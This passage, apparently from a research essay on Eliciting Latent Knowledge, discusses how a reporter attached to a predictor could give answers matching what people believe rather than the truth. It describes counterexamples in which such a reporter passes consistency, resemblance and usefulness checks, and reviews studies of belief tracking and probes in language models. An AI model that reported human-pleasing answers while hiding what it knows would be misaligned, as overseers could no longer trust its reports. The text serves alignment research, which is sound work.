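Size matters somewhat here, because searching for shortcuts is most useful when each further variable takes a lot of computation. But the shortcut is safe in training only because human beliefs and the facts agree there. This reporter is also not a pure human simulator, since it sometimes finds the argument about the real diamond first and then answers directly. If we examined its states mainly in such cases, we would find a good model of the vault and no sign of the other way it can reach an answer.

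Contest entrants tried several other ways to limit what a reporter reads, such as penalising the number of states it uses. If the reporter can choose its states case by case, the Alignment Research Center finds essentially the same counterexample, because determining what a person will believe may take fewer states than determining the truth. Requiring a fixed set of states for each question would prevent this, but may also stop the translator from working. For instance, a predictor that keeps a list of statements about the world might store the fact about the diamond in a different place each time.

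Another option is to compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it, keeping enough to answer many questions but not enough to reconstruct the video, so that a human simulator has nothing to work from. In the counterexample, the compressor itself simulates the person and keeps only the person's conclusions. This summary can be shorter than any that a translator could use, because it leaves out everything that has no meaning in human terms. It also fits the labels, because the person's conclusions are correct on the labeled cases. Alignment Research Center isn't sure that such a compressor is practical, since the simplest version would have to list every possible world.

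### Meeting a consistency check with a better model

A human simulator treats each case separately, so comparing its answers across cases may expose it. It might report tampering in one case but not in an almost identical one, only because a clue is visible in the first. Christiano and colleagues propose penalising such inconsistencies, including the strong negative correlation between tampering and a safe diamond in the strange-correlations example. A bad reporter would have no information about which other cases its answers will be compared with, so its false answers should be hard to keep consistent.

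The counterexample starts with the human simulator's probabilities, looks for suspicious correlations that the human model produces, and adjusts the probabilities to remove them without changing what they imply about the video. When feature X is present, for example, the reporter could give tampering a 29 per cent chance and the diamond's being safe an independent 29 per cent chance. Together these imply a 50 per cent chance that the diamond looks safe, which matches the predictor. This removes the suspicious correlation, but the answers are still wrong. On videos where the diamond looks safe, the reporter now gives a 59 per cent chance that it is safe. The original simulator gave about 50 per cent, and the predictor's figures imply about 2 per cent, so passing the check for correlations has made the answer slightly worse.

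To make the adjustment, the reporter needs to know whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond will look safe when X is present. It could find out by running the predictor on many cases, but this would take a great deal of computation. Christiano and colleagues suggest that it could use an intermediate net, larger than the human's but smaller than the predictor's. Suppose the human's net has N variables, the intermediate net has 2N, and the predictor's has 10¹² × N. Running the intermediate net 1,000 times would then mean computing 2,000N values. A translator that read each of the predictor's variables once would read 500 million times as many.

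This counterexample depends on overlap as well as size. The intermediate model has to share enough with the human model to identify its mistakes, and enough with the predictor for those mistakes to be real. In the example, it needs an arrow from X to how the diamond looks, but not one from X to tampering, so it can correct the human model's forecasts of the video without containing the fact that the owner wants to know.

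The penalty may therefore lead to a bad reporter whose model of the world is more accurate than the human simulator's. Its resemblance score could rise while its answers became no more direct. Christiano and colleagues consider their argument far from conclusive, and think some consistency check might still give the translator a large computational advantage. But they suspect that some false story will always pass such checks, because otherwise consistency alone would establish the truth.

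Rewarding a reporter for being useful to people has a similar weakness. One contest proposal was to reward answers that help a person predict the rest of a video. Alignment Research Center points out that a human simulator does this better than a translator. If someone has corrupted the camera and stolen the diamond, a person told that the diamond is gone will expect to see an empty pedestal, while a person told that it is safe will correctly expect to see a diamond. The false answer is more useful because it fits the person's model of how cameras work.

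### Comparing the structures directly

In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski considers a much more literal test of resemblance. To find where the predictor represents hurricanes, for example, we would look for a part of its computation where changes spread in the same way as they do in the human model and in a real hurricane.

Demski rejects the proposal because of the reversed arrows mentioned earlier, which appear when a system reasons from evidence instead of running its model forwards. A common method for such reasoning, *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), keeps the observed variables fixed and starts with guesses for the others. It then repeatedly redraws each guessed variable from its probability distribution given the current values of all the other variables.

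We can try this with the guard's three-variable net when the video shows a diamond. If the current guess is that there is no fake picture, the diamond must be there, because nothing else could explain the video. If the current guess is that there is a fake picture, the video is no evidence about the diamond, and its chance of being there goes back to 90 per cent. Repeatedly redrawing the two guesses gives the right result, with the diamond there in about 99.9 per cent of the draws.

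In the vault, the diamond and the fake picture both affect the video, and neither affects the other. In this computation, changing the guess about the fake picture changes the guess about the diamond, and neither guess affects the video, which stays fixed. So the computation contains neither of the net's two arrows, although it performs correct inference on that net.

This counterexample doesn't depend on overlap or size. A direct translator fails the test if the predictor reasons in this way, and so does a human simulator that uses the same method on the human net. But overlap would still be a problem if every model ran forwards. If we searched for the computation that best matches a person's model of the vault, we would often find the nested human model, because it copies the person's model.

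Demski next proposes comparing the predictor's beliefs about causes instead of the structure of its computation. Besides answering questions, the reporter has to change the predictor's state so that the predictor reasons as if some other answer were true, such as that a thief has taken the diamond but the video looks the same. The reporter then answers further questions from the altered state, without being told what the change was. A simple human simulator relies on the normal-looking video and reports that the diamond is safe, which the person who asked for the change knows is wrong.

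In a bad reporter that passes, the change to the predictor only records what the person asked for. The reporter later reads this note and simulates a person reasoning about that situation. The Alignment Research Center, which gave a version of the proposal a prize, adds that asking for the smallest possible change doesn't help, because a note can be much smaller than a real change to the predictor's beliefs. The answers sound plausible because they come from the human model, but the bad reporter succeeds mainly because it can store a message and read it later. Demski notices that it would always look for the message in the same place, whatever the question, and wonders whether this could be used to catch it.

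Christiano and colleagues briefly discuss *bisimulation*, an older approach to matching an AI's model with a person's. It pairs states of the two models so that paired states look the same and, after the same action, lead to states that are also paired. This is close to the commuting squares in the Game of Life example, and it fails only because of shared structure.

Suppose someone has stolen the diamond and corrupted the camera so well that nobody will ever notice. We want to match this state with the human state "diamond gone, fake picture in place". But people expect fakes to be discovered. If they think a fake has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered each day, they give it only a 21 per cent chance of lasting 30 days. In the human state "diamond safe", they expect a normal picture every day, which is what the camera shows. The matching procedure therefore pairs the theft with "diamond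 safe". Better tampering makes this wrong match fit better, even if the predictor's net is no larger than the human's.

Another contest proposal tests whether a reporter preserves closeness, so that small changes in the world lead to small changes in its answers. In a series of robberies, a thief puts a screen in front of the camera. Placing the screen takes one second in the first robbery and half as long in each one after that. By the tenth, it takes about two thousandths of a second, and the camera misses it. The Alignment Research Center notes that a translator would describe the ninth and tenth robberies in almost the same way, while a human simulator would suddenly switch from "gone" to "safe".

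To use this in training, we need to know when two situations are close. The obvious measure is the distance between the predictor's states, but this can fail because a predictor might describe the world in sentences, where adding the word "not" changes the state slightly but changes what it represents a lot. A correct translator would then have to give very different answers for two nearby states. It would look suspicious on this test because the predictor's states lack a structure that we expected them to share with the world.

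Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* discusses the related hope that covert tampering will resemble visible tampering, perhaps because both exploit the same unknown physics. This hope depends on a similarity between actions, so it doesn't require any difference in structure between the reporters.

We could also reverse the resemblance test and look for the human model inside the reporter. Several contest entries proposed comparing the reporter with a separate model that is known to predict human behaviour, and penalising any similarity. In Calvin McCarter's version, called "mind-blindness", training penalises the reporter if an additional network can infer the human-predicting model's states from the reporter's states. The Alignment Research Center replies that a simulator could contain the similarity in a form that such a search would miss, and could still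 need less computation than a translator.

Overlap is a problem for this proposal even if nothing is hidden. People are usually right about the diamond, so a translator's state for the diamond also predicts their beliefs about it well. In the earlier set of 101 situations with one hidden theft, a neuron that tracks the real diamond matches the guard's belief in 100. A penalty on states that help predict human beliefs would therefore punish the translator almost as much as the simulator.

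It seems more promising to test for aspects of human behaviour that differ from the correct answers, such as how uncertain people are, as Alignment Research Center suggests. When the guard hears that thefts have become common, the guard's confidence after seeing a diamond on the screen falls from 99.9 to 99 per cent, even if the diamond hasn't moved. A simulator has to work out that change to predict the guard's answer, but a translator doesn't. A reporter whose answers follow the guard's confidence in this way is therefore probably simulating the guard.

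## Do language models' internal maps follow the world or human beliefs about it?

A test that uses human mistakes needs topics where people's beliefs and the world have different structures. Several groups have studied such topics in language models, which learn mostly from text that people wrote. We can ask whether a language model's internal states share the structure of the world or the structure that people see in it. This is similar to our question about the reporter, though a language model isn't a reporter attached to a vault's predictor.

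### When a match is informative

Suppose we list the distances between every pair of items in some subject as they are in the world, as people judge them, and as they appear in a model's internal states. If the world list and the human list are identical, the model's list must match both equally well. If the two lists have correlation ρ, the model's correlations with them can differ by at most √(2(1 − ρ)), which is 0.2 for ρ = 0.98 and 0.02 for ρ = 0.9998.

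Researchers have studied at least four subjects in which the two lists differ more.

| Subject | In the world | For people |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Wavelengths lie on a line from violet to red | Similarity forms a circle, with purple between red and violet |
| Pitch | Frequencies lie on a line | Notes an octave apart sound alike, so the line coils into a spiral |
| Stars | Positions in three dimensions | Positions on a dome |
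| Cities | Reno is west of San Diego | Most people think it is east |

If eight colours are evenly spaced, the first and last are seven steps apart on a line but only one step apart on a circle. Across all 28 pairs of colours, the correlation between the line distances and the circle distances is 0.48, so a model that followed the line exactly would score 1 against the line and 0.48 against the circle.

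### Colour

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, studied BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three early language models trained only on text. They recorded the models' internal states for colour words in simple sentences. For the 18 most common colour words, they compared how similar these states were with how similar the colours are in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance reflects how different two colours look to people.

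For the best layer of BERT, the rank correlation was 0.24. This means that BERT and CIELAB give the same ranking of which of two pairs of colours is more alike about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The correlation was no longer significant when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours. But fastText, a simpler method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, scored 0.23, so most of this structure is available from patterns in how people use the words.

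Abdou and colleagues didn't compare the models with wavelengths, and couldn't have for words like pink, grey and black, which have no single wavelength. But in both BERT and CIELAB, violet's nearest neighbours include pink and orange, while aqua is among the words furthest away. Violet is closer to aqua than to orange in wavelength, so here BERT follows the human colour circle.

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, studied models' answers rather than their internal states. They asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs drawn from 14 colours with wavelengths from 434 to 674 nanometres. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples, and they averaged ten answers for each pair. GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.89 with people's. They also used GPT-4's ratings of a larger set of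 colours to draw a map, which formed the familiar colour wheel.

This is weaker evidence for the human structure than it looks, because the prompts gave each colour as a hex code, which specifies how much red, green and blue light a screen should emit. Screens use these three because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor, so the codes already contain much of the human structure. Red is (255, 0, 0), yellow is (255, 255, 0) and magenta is (255, 0, 255), so red is as close to magenta as to yellow. Continuing from yellow through green, cyan and blue leads back to magenta, which completes the circle. A model could therefore get a circle just by comparing the numbers. The same problem affects *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (Singh and Chopra, 2026), which gave hex codes to four open models and found a colour circle in the middle layers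 that weakened in later ones.

In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) used people's own descriptions of colours, such as "dull teal", in ten languages instead of hex codes. They tested six models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and found that the models' representations of colour matched CIELAB only weakly. Scores on CKA, the measure used earlier to compare networks, ranged from about 0 to 0.2 and typically fell by about 80 per cent between the best layer and the last. Representations in different languages matched each other much more closely, with scores from 0.15 to 0.7. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models have learned how languages name colours more than how colours look.

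Two of their other results support this. In the model Gemma-2-9B, descriptions that contain a basic colour word such as "red" reached a CKA of 0.40 with CIELAB, while the rest reached 0.10. When they repeated the comparison on small samples, three of five models matched CIELAB best at the input layer, before the network had combined the words. But they didn't compare the models directly with a map of naming habits, so the conclusion rests on the weak match with CIELAB and the stronger match between languages.

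Another way to separate the influence of human usage from that of the world is to keep the colours the same and change the language. Russian has separate basic words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*). Marjieh and colleagues asked people and GPT-4 to name 330 colour samples. In Russian, people most often chose *siniy* for 29 samples and *goluboy* for 26, while GPT-4 most often chose *siniy* for 18 and *goluboy* for 33. GPT-4 received the same colour codes in English and Russian, so its division between the two blues must come from how Russian speakers use the words.

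Images don't necessarily bring a model's map of colour closer to the physical properties of light. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a model's internal states for 100 hues spaced evenly around a standard computer colour wheel. The states form a closed loop, as we would expect from the inputs, but the greens bunch together. The paper attributes the bunching to the influence of colour words. Human vision could also explain it, because many of the wheel's greens look nearly the same to us.

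The colour experiments suggest that the models' colour maps follow human perception or human language rather than wavelength, but they don't show that the models simulate people. Someone who thinks violet looks a little like red isn't making a mistake about wavelengths. If we ask how similar two colours look, the colour circle gives the right answer, and a direct translator would give the same one. A better test would ask which of two colours has a wavelength closer to violet's, and check whether the circle distorts the answer.

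### Pitch and stars

Research on musical pitch suggests that a model's answers and internal states can have different structures. Western listeners hear notes an octave apart, where one has twice the frequency of the other, as especially similar. Marjieh and colleagues found that the GPT models also rated these notes as especially similar, and a map of GPT-3's ratings formed a spiral with one turn per octave. Singh and Chopra instead found that notes formed a smooth arc in order of frequency in the internal states of their four models, as we would expect from frequency alone. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different models and prompts.

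Stars that look close together in the night sky can be far apart in space. Sirius and Adhara are both in the constellation Canis Major, but Sirius is about 9 light years away and Adhara about 400. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, tested whether models use the apparent arrangement or the actual one. They put each of 188 stars, constellations and other objects into 25 unfinished sentences about what lies near it in the sky. They gave these sentences to seven open models of 32 to 235 billion parameters, then predicted each object's position from the models' internal states, using a linear formula fitted to the other objects.

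In six of the seven models, the formula accounted for at most 65 to 85 per cent of the variation in position, depending on the model. The median error in these models' best layers was 12 to 21 degrees, while a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees. Berdnikov and Liokumovich checked whether more distant stars were further from the centre of this internal sphere and found no consistent relationship, so the models' map is of the sky as we see it from Earth.

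But the sentences were about how close together objects are in the night sky, and the view from Earth is correct for that. The map was much weaker with more general sentences, such as those about an object's age or temperature. To find out whether the models also have a three-dimensional map, we would need to ask them about distances through space.

A model can score low on this structural test and still have accurate information about the sky. The sky map in the seventh model, gpt-oss-120b, was much harder to find, yet when Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked the model for coordinates, it placed over 70 per cent of the objects to within one degree.

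### Cities

Geography has actual mistakes we can study. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, summarise the best-known earlier result, by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023). Gurnee and Tegmark found that Llama-2 models represent space and time linearly, so a weighted sum of neurons' activities can recover a place's coordinates or an event's date. The result held at several scales and for different prompts, and some single neurons tracked place or time.

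Feuerstein and colleagues found similar information in the outputs of commercial models that turn a text into a list of numbers. They averaged the lists for a few early texts, did the same for a few late ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction for time. Ranking other texts along this direction put them in roughly chronological order.

These results show that the models encode a lot of information about where and when things are. They don't show whether the models follow the world or human beliefs about it, because people's mental maps are mostly right. Suppose the longitudes of a country's cities have a standard deviation of 15 degrees, and people misplace each city at random by about 3 degrees. The human map then has a correlation of 0.98 with the real one and accounts for 96 per cent of the variation in true longitude, so a model that had copied it would score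 very well. Researchers also fit the weighted sum to the true coordinates, which could correct a consistent distortion in the model's own map.

We can learn more from the places people get wrong. *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models* (Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf, 2024) describes a 1978 experiment in which Stevens and Coupe asked people in San Diego to draw the direction to Reno, Nevada. Most drew a line to the northeast, but Reno is to the northwest, about two and a half degrees of longitude west of San Diego. Stevens and Coupe's explanation is that people remember where the states are and which state each city is in, so they infer that San Diego is west of Reno because most of California is west of Nevada.

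Fulman and colleagues tested whether language models make the same mistake. They asked three models for the direction between 14 pairs of cities, ten times each. For seven pairs, judging by the positions of the larger regions the cities are in gives the wrong answer. For example, people tend to place Toronto further north than Portland because Canada is north of the United States.

| Model | Correct when regions mislead | Correct on other pairs |
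|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 86% |
| Llama-2 | 7% | 89% |

A model that correctly placed Reno north of San Diego but guessed between east and west would be right half the time. All three models did worse than that on the misleading pairs, so they weren't simply guessing. They usually got the main direction right, such as placing Toronto east of Portland, and got the smaller component wrong, as people do. But seven pairs is a small sample, and some were also hard because the smaller component was so slight. The line from Portland to Toronto, for example, is only four degrees from due east.

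GPT-4 also gave the correct coordinates for Portland and Toronto but got the direction between them wrong. This is close to the problem ELK addresses, since the model had the information needed for the right answer but gave the common human one.

*GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) put a larger set of these questions to GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. It correctly answered seven of ten questions with misleading regions, and two of four about another human habit, treating Europe and North America as more closely aligned than they are. When the prompt included the cities' coordinates, it got all 14 right. It got all eight questions about two other human distortions wrong, with or without coordinates.

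So newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but there were too few questions to say how many fewer. Adding coordinates also turns a question about geography into a comparison of two numbers, so we can conclude from the improvement that GPT-4.1 can compare the numbers, but not what its internal map looks like.

None of these studies tests the internal map on places whose locations people misjudge. We could use other cities to fit a formula that predicts longitude from the model's internal states, then apply it to Reno and San Diego and see which it puts further west. The formula would have to be accurate to about a degree, or we would have to average over many such pairs. If the map had the human distortion, the model would have learned the geography incorrectly. If the map was right and only the model's answer was wrong, the mistake would arise in turning the map into an answer, which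 is much closer to what a human simulator does.

Even then, a shared mistake wouldn't prove that the model was imitating people. Fulman and colleagues suggest that models might learn the errors from text that contains them or from text that simplifies geography, or might make them because they tend to rely on associations between concepts. A model that stores "Reno is in Nevada" and "Nevada is east of California" can make Stevens and Coupe's mistake without representing what anyone believes.

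Truong and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. When they gave 14 models a city's coordinates, the models named the right country 59 to 97 per cent of the time but the right city only 1 to 23 per cent. However, a model with any imprecise map would also name the right country more often than the right city.

### Common misconceptions

Many people wrongly believe that Reno is east of San Diego. This and the many other common misconceptions should make good test cases, because a signal for truth and a signal for popular belief would have opposite values on each one.

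We could look for a truth signal by training a *probe*, a simple classifier, to separate true statements from false ones using a model's internal states. Like the neuron for the guard's belief, a probe that tracked popular belief would look almost perfect unless the statements included enough misconceptions.

We also have to separate both signals from what people are likely to *write*. Many people have written that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, and many have written that it isn't. People rarely write down some things that everyone believes, such as that a chair is smaller than a house. A good set of statements would therefore vary truth, popularity and frequency in text independently.

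We could check whether a probe had found a general signal by training it on one topic, such as geography, and testing it on misconceptions about another, such as medicine. A probe that had only learned which cities people misplace should fail on the new topic. The experiments on colours, stars and cities don't include such a test, so they leave open how well a model's internal signals for truth and popular belief can be told apart, and whether the separation would carry over to new topics.

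### Does everything in text come through human beliefs?

A more general objection is that people write the text language models are trained on, so even when a model's internal states match the world, the match might come entirely through human beliefs.

Williams discusses a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in which two people on separate islands talk by telegraph while a clever octopus listens in on the cable. The octopus learns the patterns well enough to take over one side of the conversation, but it has never connected the signals for "coconut" with any coconut. Bender and Koller think language models that learn only from text are in the same position.

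In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant reaches a related conclusion by asking what makes a scientific model or a city map represent one thing and not another. Ruyant argues that a language model represents a class of appropriate text, which its makers help define. They remove duplicates and low-quality text, often judging quality by similarity to trusted sources such as Wikipedia, and then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers. On this view, a language model's map of cities would be part of a model of how people ought to write about cities.

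Text contains much more than common beliefs. The coordinates in an atlas come from surveys, and someone who copies them may still wrongly imagine that Reno is east of San Diego. Text can also have structure that no writer put there on purpose. For example, Feuerstein and colleagues mention earlier work that approximately recovered the relative positions of places from how often words occur together.

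Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. Using probes on the model's internal states, the researchers could predict whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. This shows that a model can recover a structure that its training text never describes. It doesn't show whether models follow the world or human beliefs, though, because Othello players can see the whole board and their beliefs about it are normally correct.

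If a model is right where most people are wrong, it can't just be repeating majority opinion, but it might still be repeating experts, whose beliefs are human beliefs too. We could test for this by training a model only on text from before anyone noticed some mistake, then checking whether its internal states follow the mistake or the truth. In the vault, we only want to know whether the answer depends on what one particular guard would believe, so it doesn't matter if the predictor originally learned about transistors from engineers' writing.

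A model that predicts many kinds of text may need to track both the world and people's beliefs about it. For example, the coordinates an atlas gives for Reno depend on where the city is, but the next line of a traveller's story may depend on where the traveller thinks it is.

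## Do networks build a second world model to track someone else's beliefs?

A network that predicts both atlases and travellers' stories could track the travellers' beliefs in two ways. It could run its own world model on the evidence a traveller has, or it could keep a separate model of how the traveller thinks. A human simulator has the same two options, and how closely its model of human beliefs mirrors the world depends on which it uses.

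### One model run twice, or two models

Suppose the colleague who put a fake picture in front of the SmartVault's camera wants to predict what the guard will say. The colleague can set aside what they know about the picture and reason from the video alone. The three-variable net then gives a 99.9 per cent chance that the diamond is there, and the guard will say the same. The colleague needs only one net, which they use once with all their own evidence and once with the guard's. Someone who kept a second net just for the guard would make the same prediction.

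The two methods give different answers when the guard's model differs from the predictor's. In the strange-correlations example, the guard doesn't know that feature X makes tampering likely. If the predictor runs its own net on what the guard can see, it gets about a 2 per cent chance that a safe-looking diamond is really safe, so it would expect the guard to be very worried. But the guard puts the chance at about 50 per cent. To predict that, the predictor has to use the guard's figure for tampering. It could take the figure from a separate model of the guard, or temporarily change that one number in its own net.

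A simulator that uses the predictor's own net has states that share exactly as much structure with the world as the predictor's do, so comparing variables and arrows can't distinguish it from a direct translator. One that uses a copy of the guard's net shares only the structure the guard gets right, and a simplified copy might share much less.

However, a simulator that runs the predictor's own net gets its result in the predictor's variables, so the reporter still has to find the diamond among them before it can answer, just as a direct translator does. If the predictor models the world in atoms, this kind of simulator needs the translator's whole mapping from atoms to human concepts, plus a way to rerun the net with less evidence, so it is unlikely to be simpler than the translator. Christiano and colleagues' argument that a simulator can be simpler when the predictor is very large therefore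 works only for a simulator with a separate model in human terms.

### Simulation and theory in psychology

Robins's *Mindreading and Tacit Knowledge* reviews a similar debate among philosophers and psychologists about how people predict one another. According to *theory-theory*, we use a body of knowledge about how beliefs and desires lead to behaviour, much as we use rules of grammar that we can't state. According to *simulation theory*, we don't need this knowledge because we can use our own minds instead. Alvin Goldman, a leading defender of simulation, says that people predict a decision by running their own decision-making on "pretend inputs".

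Daniel Dennett objected that we can't simulate a suspension bridge without knowing a lot about suspension bridges, so simulating a mind should require knowledge of minds. Goldman replied that a person can use their own mind to simulate someone else's. This works if the two people think in similar ways and the simulator starts from beliefs and desires similar to the other person's.

Defenders of simulation theory mostly accept that simulating another person requires at least one piece of theory, the assumption that other people would think as we would in their circumstances. Robins goes further and argues that simulation is a way of using unstated psychological knowledge, so the two theories don't really compete.

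We can leave that dispute open, because the important question for a reporter is whether the network uses the same internal states to interpret a video and to predict what the guard will infer from it. If it does, changing how the network models cameras should change both its own inferences and those it expects the guard to make. If it models the guard's beliefs separately, we should be able to change one without the other.

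### A predictor that already models people

A reporter could reuse the predictor's model of people instead of building its own. Christiano and colleagues think this is almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and the reporter together. They also warn against sharing the predictor's parameters with the reporter to speed up its learning, because this might push training towards a reporter that imitates people.

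Paul Christiano's earlier writing treated this kind of reuse as the main example of how training could go wrong. The 2021 report instead focuses on a reporter that models people by itself, for two reasons. First, a reporter that can't reuse the predictor's model could still build its own. A method that defeats this reporter has to rely on something other than simplicity, so it would probably work against reuse too. Second, the example applies to predictors in any domain, whether or not they model people. Christiano and colleagues call the change of focus a small step forward.

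They also ask whether reuse could make the problem easier. Their penalty on reporters that work with many predictors fails if the predictor is simple to describe. A predictor that contains a model of people may not be simple, so the penalty might work there. But the translator and the human simulator both fully specify how a person answers questions, so they are equally useful for describing that model. The translator gains no advantage from this and still has to make up for its greater complexity elsewhere.

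Reuse may not always be easy. A predictor that represents the world as atoms might forecast the guard's speech from the atoms in the guard's brain. To read the guard's beliefs directly, a reporter would have to identify them from those atoms, which is another translation problem.

### Reading a character's belief from a network

Language models also have to keep track of who knows what, and researchers can look inside them to see how. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories like one in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker then swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. They followed each story with a statement about what was in the pitcher, and recorded the activity of each attention head (a part of the network that moves information between words) in Mistral-7B,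 a small open model.

For each head, they trained one linear probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor would think so. Many heads encoded whether the statement was true. For Noor's belief, the probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80 per cent accurate.

That figure implies that the best heads contain something closer to Noor's belief itself than separate signals for whether a statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap. Noor's opinion of a statement depends on both facts. If Noor saw the swap, Noor accepts the true statement, and if not, the false one. A linear probe can only add up signals, so if a head carried just those two facts separately, a probe could get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75 per cent.

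Zhu and colleagues then changed the heads' activity while the model answered questions about what characters believed, pushing it in the direction that a joint probe associated with a character believing something false. They did the same with a second small model, DeepSeek-7B.

| Model | Correct when the character sees the change | Correct when the character doesn't | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
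| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, after the push | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, after the push | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Pushing in random directions made little difference, so the models seem to use these states. Mistral became much better at telling the two versions apart. DeepSeek mostly shifted towards saying that characters were mistaken, and got both versions right about as often as before.

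These results show that a network can have separate states for a fact and for someone's belief about it, but not how the network works out the belief. It could work out whether Noor would accept a statement by building a second model of the whole coffee shop, by rerunning the first model, or by applying a simple rule that people don't know about changes they didn't see.

### One record and a note of who can see it

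Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model tracks characters' beliefs. In their stories, two characters each fill an opaque container with a drink. For example, Bob fills one with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. The researchers ask the model what one character believes a container holds, and it should answer "unknown" if that character couldn't know. They mainly studied Llama-3-70B, and each experiment used 80 cases that it had answered correctly.

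They found that the model tags each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It stores the tags for the character and container with the word for the drink. When asked about Carla's container, the model uses the tags to select the second drink, then looks back at the word for that drink to retrieve its name.

Copying internal states from a second story into the original reveals these steps. In the second story, Carla comes first and pours tea, so the answer to the same question about her is "tea". Prakash and colleagues copied the state at the end of the prompt from this story into the original one. When they copied it after layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", as we would expect if the state already contained the drink. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the answer became "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At that stage the state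 must have represented "the first drink", which was beer in the original story.

Prakash and colleagues also added sentences saying whether one character could see what the other did. When they replaced the model's states for "cannot observe" with those for "can observe", its answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. The model seems to use the sentence to look up the other character's actions, although the evidence for exactly what it retrieves is preliminary.

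In these stories, the model represents characters' beliefs with the same structure it uses for the actual scene, instead of building a second scene for each character. It retrieves the drink that Carla believes is in the container from the same word that records the actual drink, and tracks who has access to it. The experiment also avoids the main worry about flexible matching between networks and algorithms, because it swaps the model's whole state at a given word without first applying a learned transformation.

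But the characters in these stories are always either right or ignorant. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in the set of stories that includes Noor's, where some characters are wrong. A single record could handle that case too, because the story mentions the oat milk before the swap and the model could point to the earlier entry. The guard in the strange-correlations example would be harder to handle, because the guard's 50 per cent isn't in the record. The model would have to work it out from the guard's own view of how often vaults tamper with their cameras. So we have good evidence of sharing when people lack information, but not when they reason from a different model.

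### Two sets of answers in one model

Researchers have also deliberately trained models to reason wrongly. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained a separate copy of each of eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, making 96 copies in all. Each copy learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained Bob. In the addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he would say that 25 + 14 = 49 is true.

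Mallen and colleagues then trained linear probes on the models' states in Alice's prompts and tested them in Bob's. They scored each probe by how often it rated a true statement above a false one, then rescaled the scores so that 0 per cent matched a probe that had learned Bob's answers and 100 per cent matched one that had learned the truth from Alice's prompts. The best method reached 89 per cent on this scale. When they trained it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it reached 75 per cent. That 75 per cent means it rated a true statement above a false one about 79 per cent of the time on average, compared with 53 per cent at the bottom of the scale and 87 per cent at the top.

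So a model can still carry the right answer, especially in its middle layers, while it gives someone else's. The researchers could also detect when this was happening. They used a method that learned what normal probe outputs looked like from Alice's easy questions alone, then looked for unusual patterns. Given a hard question from Bob and one from Alice, it ranked Bob's as more unusual 95 per cent of the time.

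Bob isn't much like the SmartVault's guard, though. In the addition questions, the model needs only to work out the true sum and change a digit to get Bob's answer. In another set, Bob decides whether one sentence contradicts another by checking for words like "not" and "never", which takes no model of the world. The probes' training labels also came from Alice's prompts, where Bob's rule would have given many wrong answers, so a probe that tracked Bob's opinion would have done badly in training. A reporter in the SmartVault could track the guard's opinion and still do well in training, because that opinion fits every label.

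Probes trained without labels are more likely to find someone's opinion instead of the truth. The best-known method, *contrast-consistent search*, looks for a probe that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, and that is confident about which is true. The idea is that a network's knowledge should have this pattern and few other things would. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that every yes-or-no feature of the questions has this pattern. If a probe gives "the diamond is there" a probability of 1 and its negation 0 whenever the guard thinks the diamond is there, it gets a perfect score even after a hidden theft.

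One experiment used film reviews to test unsupervised probes on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Each prompt included a review and a randomly chosen opinion from Alice, a supposed expert, on whether it was positive or negative. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion but failed to predict whether the review was actually positive. The model still represented both, but Alice's opinion was more prominent.

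A probe could succeed here just by detecting the word "positive" or "negative" in the sentence about Alice, without finding anything like a belief. Another experiment makes that explanation less likely. Farquhar and colleagues described Alice's general attitude in the same words in every prompt, so the model had to infer what she would say about each text. On texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes learned Alice's answers. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

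The quirky models fit this pattern. When Mallen and colleagues trained contrast-consistent search on Alice's easy questions, it recovered 54 per cent of the gap on Bob's hard ones, but only 15 per cent when they trained it on everyone's questions together. Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to have a similar problem, because any method that looks for general features of knowledge may find a simulation of someone else's knowledge.

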